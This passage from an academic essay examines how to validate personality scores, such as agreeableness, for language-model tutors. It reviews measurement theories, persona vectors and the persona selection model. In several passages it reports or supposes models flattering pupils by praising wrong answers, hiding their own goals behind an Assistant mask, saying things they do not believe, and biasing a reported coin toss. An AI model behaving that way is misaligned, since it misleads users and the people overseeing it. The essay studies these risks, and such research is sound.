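The same assistants give very different results on the two scales, which supports Borsboom's view that validity belongs to tests. But the 82 percent includes any habit of giving socially approved answers, which may also be real and cause the ratings.

Whether the questionnaire is valid for agreeableness then depends on how much of the variation in scores agreeableness has to cause, which the 2004 definition doesn't specify. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, considers two extreme ways to complete the definition. On the strict reading, all variations in the attribute cause variations in the scores, and nothing else affects the scores. No test of people could meet this standard. An intelligence test, for example, has too few questions to register every small difference in intelligence, and motivation, concentration and mood also affect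 the results.

On the lenient reading, a test is valid for an attribute if some variations in the attribute cause some variations in the scores. Larroulet Philippi thinks this is the most plausible reading of Borsboom and his co-authors, and points out a strange consequence. If intelligence has some effect on income, and income affects how often people travel for pleasure, then a good survey of holiday travel is a valid test of intelligence. Heat and air pollution on the day also affect exam results, so exams would be valid measures of both. The tutor's questionnaire could be valid at once for agreeableness, a tendency to choose high numbers and a tendency to seek approval.

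One can defend the 2004 paper by replying that such tests are valid but bad, because a test needs other qualities besides validity. Larroulet Philippi sees little use in calling a test valid if nobody should use it. He also warns that critics who now call a biased test invalid would have to call it biased but valid, which would confuse everyone.

He does not think a threshold between the extremes solves the problem, because the requirements depend on the purpose. The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, which has seventeen questions, may be good enough to show that depression is more common in one region than in another. It is not always good enough to test a drug, because some of the questions are about sleep, and a sleeping pill that does nothing for depression would improve those answers and therefore the total score. Likewise, the tutor's questionnaire might work for checking whether a new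 instruction changed one assistant, if its tendency to choose high numbers stays the same, but not for ranking assistants that differ in that tendency.

Larroulet Philippi argues that even the degree of validity can depend on the purpose, so replacing the threshold with degrees does not remove the difficulty either. Suppose questionnaire P is almost free of noise but scores one company's assistants 0.3 points too high, while questionnaire Q has no such bias but has noise of 0.3 points. P is better for finding out whether a prompt changed one assistant, because the extra 0.3 points are in both the before and after scores. Q is better for comparing assistants from different companies, because repeating the test reduces Q's noise but not P's bias.

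His argument succeeds against the idea that a test can be called valid without saying for what purpose. It is less effective against the causal condition, which he keeps. If differences in agreeableness have no effect on the ratings, the questionnaire fails for every purpose that involves measuring agreeableness. The purpose determines only how strong the effect must be and which other causes of the ratings are acceptable.

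Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking psychological measurement*, defend a version that includes that requirement. They say valid measurement needs only a causal relation "of sufficient strength" from the attribute to the outcome. They also distinguish a procedure's validity potential from the realised validity of particular scores. A questionnaire could have the potential to measure agreeableness and still produce invalid scores from thirty assistants that agree with every statement. Researchers would then have to report evidence for each sample, which most studies of language models could do easily. Larroulet Philippi's question of what the strength must be sufficient for still applies, and a developer choosing a tutor has to answer it before looking at the scores.

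### Changing a model's internal state

Higgins and colleagues recommend starting from the interventionist theory of causation when studying causal relations. On this theory, one thing causes another if changing the first would change the second while other influences stay fixed. Researchers can make such changes inside a language model. In 2025, a group at Anthropic described "persona vectors", directions in a model's internal activity that go with traits such as sycophancy. The group had a model answer questions under instructions that encouraged a trait and under instructions that discouraged it, then took the average difference in internal activity. Adding this difference while the model was writing made the trait stronger in its replies, as rated by another model. If a developer did the same for agreeableness and the questionnaire score rose from 4.4 to 4.9, the experiment would show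 that the internal state can cause the answers.

The experiment would not show that the state explains why one candidate scores 4.4 and another 3.9. Alcohol makes many people talkative, but sober people differ in talkativeness for other reasons. The developer would need evidence that the candidates ordinarily differ in this state and that removing the difference narrows the gap in scores, which is difficult because separately trained models do not represent things in the same internal coordinates. The experiment also would not show that the state is agreeableness. Its name comes from the instructions researchers used to find it, and the same instructions might pick out a readiness to praise or to give way. A developer could test this by strengthening the state and then giving the assistant a pupil who insists on a wrong answer. If the assistant rates itself as more sympathetic and also tells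 the pupil that the answer is right, the state may be closer to sycophancy than to agreeableness.

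## Choosing a framework without a theory of what the models are

Suppose the developer strengthens an internal state, and the assistant then rates itself as more sympathetic and approves more wrong answers. The developer still would not know whether the state is part of a character the model is portraying, a lasting property of the model, or a by-product of patterns in its training text. Researchers hold at least four accounts of what a language model is, and these lead to different expectations about trait scores.

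### Four accounts of a language model

The simplest account treats a language model as a predictor that reproduces patterns in its training text. Lin applies this to trait scores. A model that reliably scores as agreeable may be reproducing what is typical of its training text, so the score would be repeatable without reflecting any disposition. A new system prompt changes which texts the conversation resembles, so the score may change for reasons unrelated to agreeableness, such as a different format for the answer options. Self-ratings and conduct should correlate only as far as the training text connects them, and few documents contain both a person's questionnaire answers and a record of how that person behaved.

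Other measures may still predict what a model writes. Lin reports that Ma and colleagues (2025) adapted the Implicit Association Test to measure how positively or negatively models respond to 5,000 neutral words. The results correlated above 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. If a model only reproduces patterns of text, it makes sense that its word associations predict its word choice better than its self-descriptions predict its conduct.

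Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe a system that plays roles, and compare it to a player in twenty questions, a game in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it. A person chooses an object at the start and keeps to it, but a chat assistant only gives answers that agree with its earlier ones, so several objects remain possible until late in the game. They argue that the assistant likewise never commits to one character, and that each reply rules out some of the characters it could still be. They do not claim that the model explicitly represents these characters.

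On this account, a prompt that assigns a role should change the score sharply, because it rules out most characters before the questionnaire begins. Self-ratings and behavior should agree within a conversation, where one role produces both, but much less across separate conversations. Lin cites a study in which Jiang and colleagues (2024) assigned personality profiles to models and had them write stories. The models' self-ratings matched the assigned profiles and correlated, to varying degrees, with the traits that human raters perceived in the stories.

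The account also affects how to run the test. Contreras asked each item in a new conversation, so no answer could narrow the role for the next one. If the developer asked all ten items in one conversation, the answers would probably agree more, but part of the agreement would come from the conversation.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it learns to predict text. In their view, post-training, which turns the model into a chat assistant, then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They also argue that users mostly interact with this character and that its traits largely explain what the chat assistant does.

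The evidence includes odd results about how training generalizes. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying the United States has 38 states. Marks and colleagues explain that the training changed which character the model was simulating, since someone who uses those names probably lives in that period. *Story Imprinting* (2026) similarly reports that when models were trained on third-person stories about human characters, the characters' traits could transfer to the Assistant, although the stories gave no direct evidence about the Assistant.

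*The Assistant Axis (2026)* studies the same idea inside the model, by recording models' internal activity as they play many characters. According to Marks and colleagues' summary, the Assistant lies at one end of a main direction of variation in that activity, close to helpful, professional human characters. The same direction exists before post-training. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, can move a model away from the Assistant end and make it behave less like the Assistant. An AI tutor that answered the questionnaire as the Assistant might therefore behave differently with a pupil in tears.

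In the formal version of the persona selection model, pre-training gives the language model a probability for each possible character, and every training example changes these probabilities as evidence would. By Bayes' rule, after a training example that contains reply $y$, the probability of character $c$ becomes

$$P(c \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'} P(y \mid c')\,P(c')}.$$

Suppose the tutor can have only one of three characters, kind, flattering or brusque, and the company trains the model on a reply that praises a wrong answer. The developer then adds a line to the system prompt that tells the tutor to be strict about errors. In this invented example, the line fits the three characters in the ratio 7 to 1 to 6.

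| Character | Probability before training | Chance of praising a wrong answer | Probability after training | Probability with the strict prompt | Agreeableness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind and honest | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 4.4 |
| Flattering | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.48 | 4.6 |
| Brusque | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 2.8 |

The average score rises from 4.16 to 4.53 with training, although the tutor gets worse. The strict prompt then lowers the score only to 4.35, but it cuts the chance of getting a flatterer from 86 to 48 percent. A developer who watched only the score could miss most of the prompt's effect.

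The result is still a distribution, so Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is a single, consistent character. They expect a prompt to matter when it gives strong evidence of a different character. Self-ratings and conduct should be related because the same character produces both, but training can break the link. They suggest that if a company trains an assistant to deny that it deserves moral consideration, the language model may represent the Assistant as believing that it does and lying. Similarly, training an assistant to call itself kind could teach it to say so without making it kinder.

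Some researchers ask whether a language model has dispositions of its own. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) locates them in persona vectors. It proposes that an instance, roughly the model as it runs in one conversation, has a general dispositional profile made up of its activity along many such vectors. A character counts as a persona only if the model adopts a stable profile that one could recognize again. Many characters a model can play would not qualify, perhaps including a nurse whom a researcher describes in fifty words.

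Marks and colleagues discuss a more radical version, in which the language model has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as a mask. At the other extreme, the language model is like an operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals. In the middle case, a simple mechanism switches between personas. A tutor trained to keep pupils engaged, for example, might learn to change character whenever a pupil lost interest. The whole system would then pursue engagement although none of its characters did.

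One experiment suggests that a model's preferences may affect text outside the Assistant's replies. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the message by writing how the coin landed. In one example, 88 percent of the time the model wrote the result that led to the task Claude preferred, and 1 percent of the time it wrote the other result. The preference appeared across 50 versions of the experiment. Before post-training, the model usually gave both results about equal probability. The unwanted task in the example was a request to harm people, so training that makes harmful text unlikely everywhere might also explain the result. Marks and colleagues do not think their observations settle which view is right.

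### Different networks and different attributes

| Account | Trait score when the system prompt changes | Self-ratings and conduct | What "agreeableness" would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor of text | Can move with any change of wording or format | Related only where the training text relates them | How often agreeable text follows a given context |
| Player of roles | Changes with the role | Agree within a conversation, much less across conversations | A trait of the role, for one conversation |
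| Trained Assistant character | Steady under ordinary prompts; changes when the prompt strongly suggests another character | Related, unless training taught a self-description that does not fit the character | A trait in the model's representation of the Assistant |
| System with dispositions of its own | The answers may change while some conduct stays the same | Can diverge, because the persona may hide the disposition | A property of the model that lasts across personas |

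A nomological network for the predictor would consist largely of laws that relate scores to wording and context. For the player of roles, the important laws would connect a prompt to the self-ratings and conduct that follow it. A network for the Assistant would need laws about the effects of training, such as how stories about patient teachers change the tutor. For a system with its own dispositions, the most informative laws would relate its conduct under one persona to its conduct under another, and those laws might not involve a questionnaire.

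The accounts also disagree about how closely the correlations between traits should match those in people. If the Assistant comes from human characters, a kind Assistant should have the other traits that writers give to kind people. This would help to justify using a network from human psychology, though stereotypes in stories may connect traits more tightly than real people's behaviour does. If the Assistant's dispositions are unrelated to any character, there is no such reason to expect its traits to correlate as they do in people.

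The choice of statistical methods also depends on what a language model is. Sühr and colleagues ask whether GPT-4 is one individual whose answers vary, or a population from which each prompt draws a new individual. The idea that the model plays roles suggests a population, while the idea that it has a lasting disposition suggests an individual. Lin thinks language models fit neither description, so researchers have to justify statistical assumptions they can usually take for granted with people.

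The evidence does not clearly favour any one account. Contreras found that models' self-ratings barely predict their conduct, which counts against the idea that one consistent character produces both. But he compared different models, while Marks and colleagues mainly explain the behaviour of a single model, so his finding conflicts with their account only indirectly. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of their post, says it is uncertain how complete the explanation is and whether it will remain accurate as post-training grows. Marks and colleagues add that the explanation did not seem to become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

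### Freiesleben's argument

Freiesleben thinks researchers can choose a framework without settling what language models are. His argument is about tests of capabilities such as reasoning, and has three premises:

1. The causal account requires more than anyone can currently show, namely that the capability exists inside the model and causes its answers.
2. Messick's and Kane's accounts avoid this requirement but say too little about what the construct means.
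3. Cronbach and Meehl's account gives the construct a meaning without assuming that it exists, and the network that psychologists have built for people is a workable start.

He concludes that Cronbach and Meehl's account is the best one for current research on language models.

On existence, Freiesleben finds it unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than just behave in ways that resemble human reasoning. He considers three replies that supporters of the causal account could give. They could point to research on the internal mechanisms of models, but he considers its results fragmentary and mostly limited to narrow topics, such as the location of Paris or the addition of numbers. They could accept that capability tests for models measure nothing, but he thinks this would discard words that help people describe and predict what models do. Or they could define a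 capability as a pattern of behaviour. Because one behaviour does not cause another, this would leave only statistical relations, much like a nomological network.

Freiesleben grants that Messick and Kane replace a question about existence with a more manageable one about evidence. He also notes that Kane says inferences about theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network.

For reasoning, Freiesleben recommends the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. The theory treats reasoning as a weighted combination of tasks, such as continuing number sequences and solving logic problems, and relates it to other abilities, including working memory. Researchers would design a test for each task, combine the results into ability scores, and check whether these scores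 correlate across models as the theory predicts. If a model scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, they would have to revise either the tests or the theory.

He does not claim that agreement with the network would show that models have the capability. He argues that if a causal structure lies behind the scores, correlations will be among its effects, so agreement is at least necessary. If there is no such structure, agreement still gives some justification for using the vocabulary of human psychology. The claim that agreement is necessary is too strong for models that hardly differ, because their scores may show no correlations even if the test works.

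### Personality is a harder case than reasoning

Freiesleben's procedure depends on questions having correct answers, which personality questionnaires lack. A model that continues the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 with 21 is right, but no rating of the statement "I sympathize with others' feelings" is right or wrong. The scoring key records which answers count toward agreeableness, not which answers are true of the model.

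Personality questions have no correct answers, so a high score on them can show less than a high score on a reasoning test. With five options per question, a model that guessed would answer ten reasoning questions correctly about once in ten million attempts. A high reasoning score therefore needs another explanation, such as ability or memorized answers. A high agreeableness score can result from a single habit, such as choosing the answer that sounds kind. Any independent check on that score has to come from the model's conduct, some of which can be judged correct or incorrect. For example, a tutor that tells a pupil that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 has made an error.

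The borrowed network is also less secure than Freiesleben's starting point, a theory of abilities that he describes as widely regarded as the best supported in its field. Sühr and colleagues doubt that researchers can start from the Big Five at all, since models and people may have no constructs in common. If they are right, a borrowed network could delay research, because researchers would keep adjusting human traits to fit results unrelated to those traits.

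Freiesleben would answer that any network can be revised and that a human network keeps words close to their ordinary meaning. The second point is stronger for personality than for reasoning, because parents who read that a tutor is agreeable will take the word in its human sense. But this is only a reason to start from the human network. If the results contradict it and the developer still calls the tutor agreeable, parents will keep drawing conclusions that the network no longer supports. The human network is therefore useful as a source of predictions to test, but whether to keep the name "agreeableness" should depend on the results.

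The objection to the causal account is weaker for personality than for reasoning. Persona vectors concern broad traits such as sycophancy, and Marks and colleagues cite research that found a feature inside GPT-4o associated with morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature increased harmful behaviour, and weakening it reduced such behaviour. These results concern much more than a single fact, such as the location of Paris. The developer would still have to connect such an internal state to the questionnaire answers and to differences between assistants, but researchers can at least attempt this.

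### Claims that need no theory

Trial lessons can support the modest claim about courtesy ratings whether the assistant is a predictor, a role or a character, so Freiesleben's criticism of Kane does not affect that claim. The accounts are still useful for designing the trial. The role-playing account is a reason to vary the system prompt, and the research on the Assistant is a reason to include lessons in which pupils become upset. If the ratings hold up in all these conditions, the developer does not have to decide which account is right.

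Supporters of the causal account can also answer that the questionnaire measures nothing anyone has identified. Freiesleben finds this answer too restrictive, but it may be correct for personality scores. Lin compares such a score to the reading of a clinical thermometer in boiling water. The thermometer stops at its maximum, so its reading is perfectly stable but gives no useful information about how hot the water is. An assistant that training has pushed toward every socially approved answer could produce a steady 4.4 in much the same way.

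A developer who accepts this answer can still report that the assistant gives high ratings to kind statements, or that it corrected 90 percent of the mistakes in a trial, but cannot treat these facts as measurements of a trait. Knowing that the questionnaire has no established meaning also keeps the developer from spending months collecting more reliable versions of the same score.

### Renaming the construct

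In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) recommends developing a computational analogue when a human construct fails in a language model. The analogue keeps the construct's theoretical role without assuming that the same process produces the behaviour. An analogue of anxiety might consist of frequent expressions of uncertainty, negative language and hesitation, without any bodily response to threat. In Lin's workflow, the choice of name depends on the evidence.

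| Kind of name | When to use it | For the tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the behaviour | By default | Tendency to endorse kind self-descriptions |
| Name of an analogue | When researchers have argued that part of the human theory carries over | Agreeableness-like response pattern |
| Human name | When the test measures the same thing in people and models | Agreeableness |

Lin's main example replaces "LLM selfhood" with "self-referential response consistency", meaning how stable and coherent a model's references to itself are across contexts. One sample item describes a user who asks about quantum entanglement, which could refer to physics, a metaphor or a film. The model can pick one meaning, point out the ambiguity, ask the user, or briefly cover every meaning. Researchers then vary the wording and check whether it chooses the same strategy. Lin would report that the responses were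 moderately stable under the tested prompts, without claiming that the model has a stable self-concept.

The example also shows that a careful name can overstate what an item measures. This item is about how a model handles an ambiguous request, and none of its answer options describes the model itself. "Consistency in handling ambiguous questions" would be a better name. Lin offers the items as an illustration and reports no data from them.

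A new name also comes without predictions. Psychologists already have expectations about how agreeable people treat children, but nobody has any about "self-referential response consistency". Researchers must work out from scratch how it relates to other behaviour, much as Cronbach and Meehl allowed for constructs that start as inductive summaries. The name of an analogue does come with part of a human theory, but someone has to show that this part applies. Lin's analogue of conscientiousness, for example, includes systematic organization and careful formatting. A model working as a tutor could produce well-organized lessons but forget what it had promised the pupil, which is closer to what most people mean by a lack of conscientiousness.

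If agreeableness has the wrong structure or does not predict a model's conduct, Lin wants researchers to drop the label and build a new construct from behaviour they can observe reliably, whereas Freiesleben would usually doubt the test first. Freiesleben's advice suits early studies with a single questionnaire, but Lin's becomes more reasonable as different kinds of test fail in the same way. Several questionnaires have already failed to reproduce the human traits, but they are similar kinds of test. The scenario-based tests that Lin cites have done better, so it is too early to give up the idea of agreeableness in models, but researchers can already stop using the name for questionnaire scores.

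### Whether the accounts are complementary

Freiesleben describes a proposal, which he attributes to Hood and Kane, that the accounts complement one another. Kane's approach would cover the practical side of testing and a nomological network would supply the theory, with a causal interpretation added where possible. Freiesleben partly agrees. He expects Cronbach and Meehl's account to benefit from Messick's and Kane's work once researchers understand the capabilities of language models better and turn to the legal and ethical effects of scores.

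The proposal works well as a way of matching frameworks to claims. If the developer predicts courtesy ratings, an interpretation/use argument is enough. If the developer says that the assistant is agreeable and will therefore also be patient with a struggling pupil, a nomological network has to connect agreeableness to patience. If the developer says that the assistant was patient because it is agreeable, agreeableness must exist as an attribute of the assistant and must have caused the patience.

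However, the accounts conflict as definitions of validity, because an interpretation can be well supported and still be false. Combining methods cannot resolve this, so the developer should state which sense of "valid" a report uses.

### One set of results under four frameworks

Suppose the developer has collected the following invented results:

- The assistant's score stayed between 4.3 and 4.5 over three months.
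- Across the thirty candidates, scores correlated 0.10 with raters' judgments of how patient each assistant was in sample lessons.
- When a prompt told the assistant to play a stern examiner, its score fell to 3.1.

The first and last of these results are realistic. Lin describes research by Huang and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on the Big Five Inventory stayed stable over about four months and across two versions, but changed when prompts assigned it a personality.

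| Framework | Conclusion | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | The predicted relation between agreeableness and patience has little support. The questionnaire, the theory or the lesson study may be at fault. | Revise one of them, then test the revision on new assistants, using measures other than self-ratings. |
| Messick | The scores are consistent, but their meaning does not carry over to another persona, and the external evidence is weak. Neither the label nor the choice of tutor has adequate support. | Study how the assistant arrives at its ratings, test rival explanations, and examine what the label and the choice would do to pupils. |
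| Kane | The score describes self-ratings under the default prompt. The inference from those ratings to lessons fails. | Drop the questionnaire from the argument, state a claim about courtesy or patience in lessons, and test it in trial lessons. |
| Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden | Prompts can change the answers, but nothing shows that agreeableness causes the differences between assistants. Whether the questionnaire is valid remains unknown. | Identify a property that exists apart from the questionnaire, change it, and see whether ratings and conduct change. |

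No framework supports choosing the tutor by its score, but the frameworks differ on what to do with the questionnaire. The correlation of 0.10 is weak but uncertain, since with thirty assistants its 95 percent interval runs from about −0.27 to 0.44. A psychologist following Cronbach and Meehl could therefore reasonably repeat the study with more assistants before giving up the questionnaire. A developer following Kane's approach has little reason to wait, because trial lessons test the assistants' tutoring directly.

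The fall to 3.1 also means something different under each of the four accounts of a language model. One would expect it if the assistant plays roles, or if the prompt gave strong evidence for a character other than the Assistant. But a text predictor would also give sterner answers after a stern prompt, and a lasting disposition could remain unchanged even though the answers became sterner.

To distinguish these possibilities, the developer could give all thirty candidates the stern prompt and have raters judge their lessons as well as their questionnaire answers. If the lessons became sterner along with the answers, the prompt would have changed more than the models' self-descriptions, as the accounts based on characters predict. If only the answers changed, the developer could try several unrelated persona prompts and compare the candidates' patience under each. If the same assistants were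 the most patient every time, that would be evidence of a lasting disposition that the questionnaire did not measure. If the order changed with small differences in wording, that would better fit the view of the model as a predictor, and the developer would then have to test the exact prompt that the tutoring service will use.
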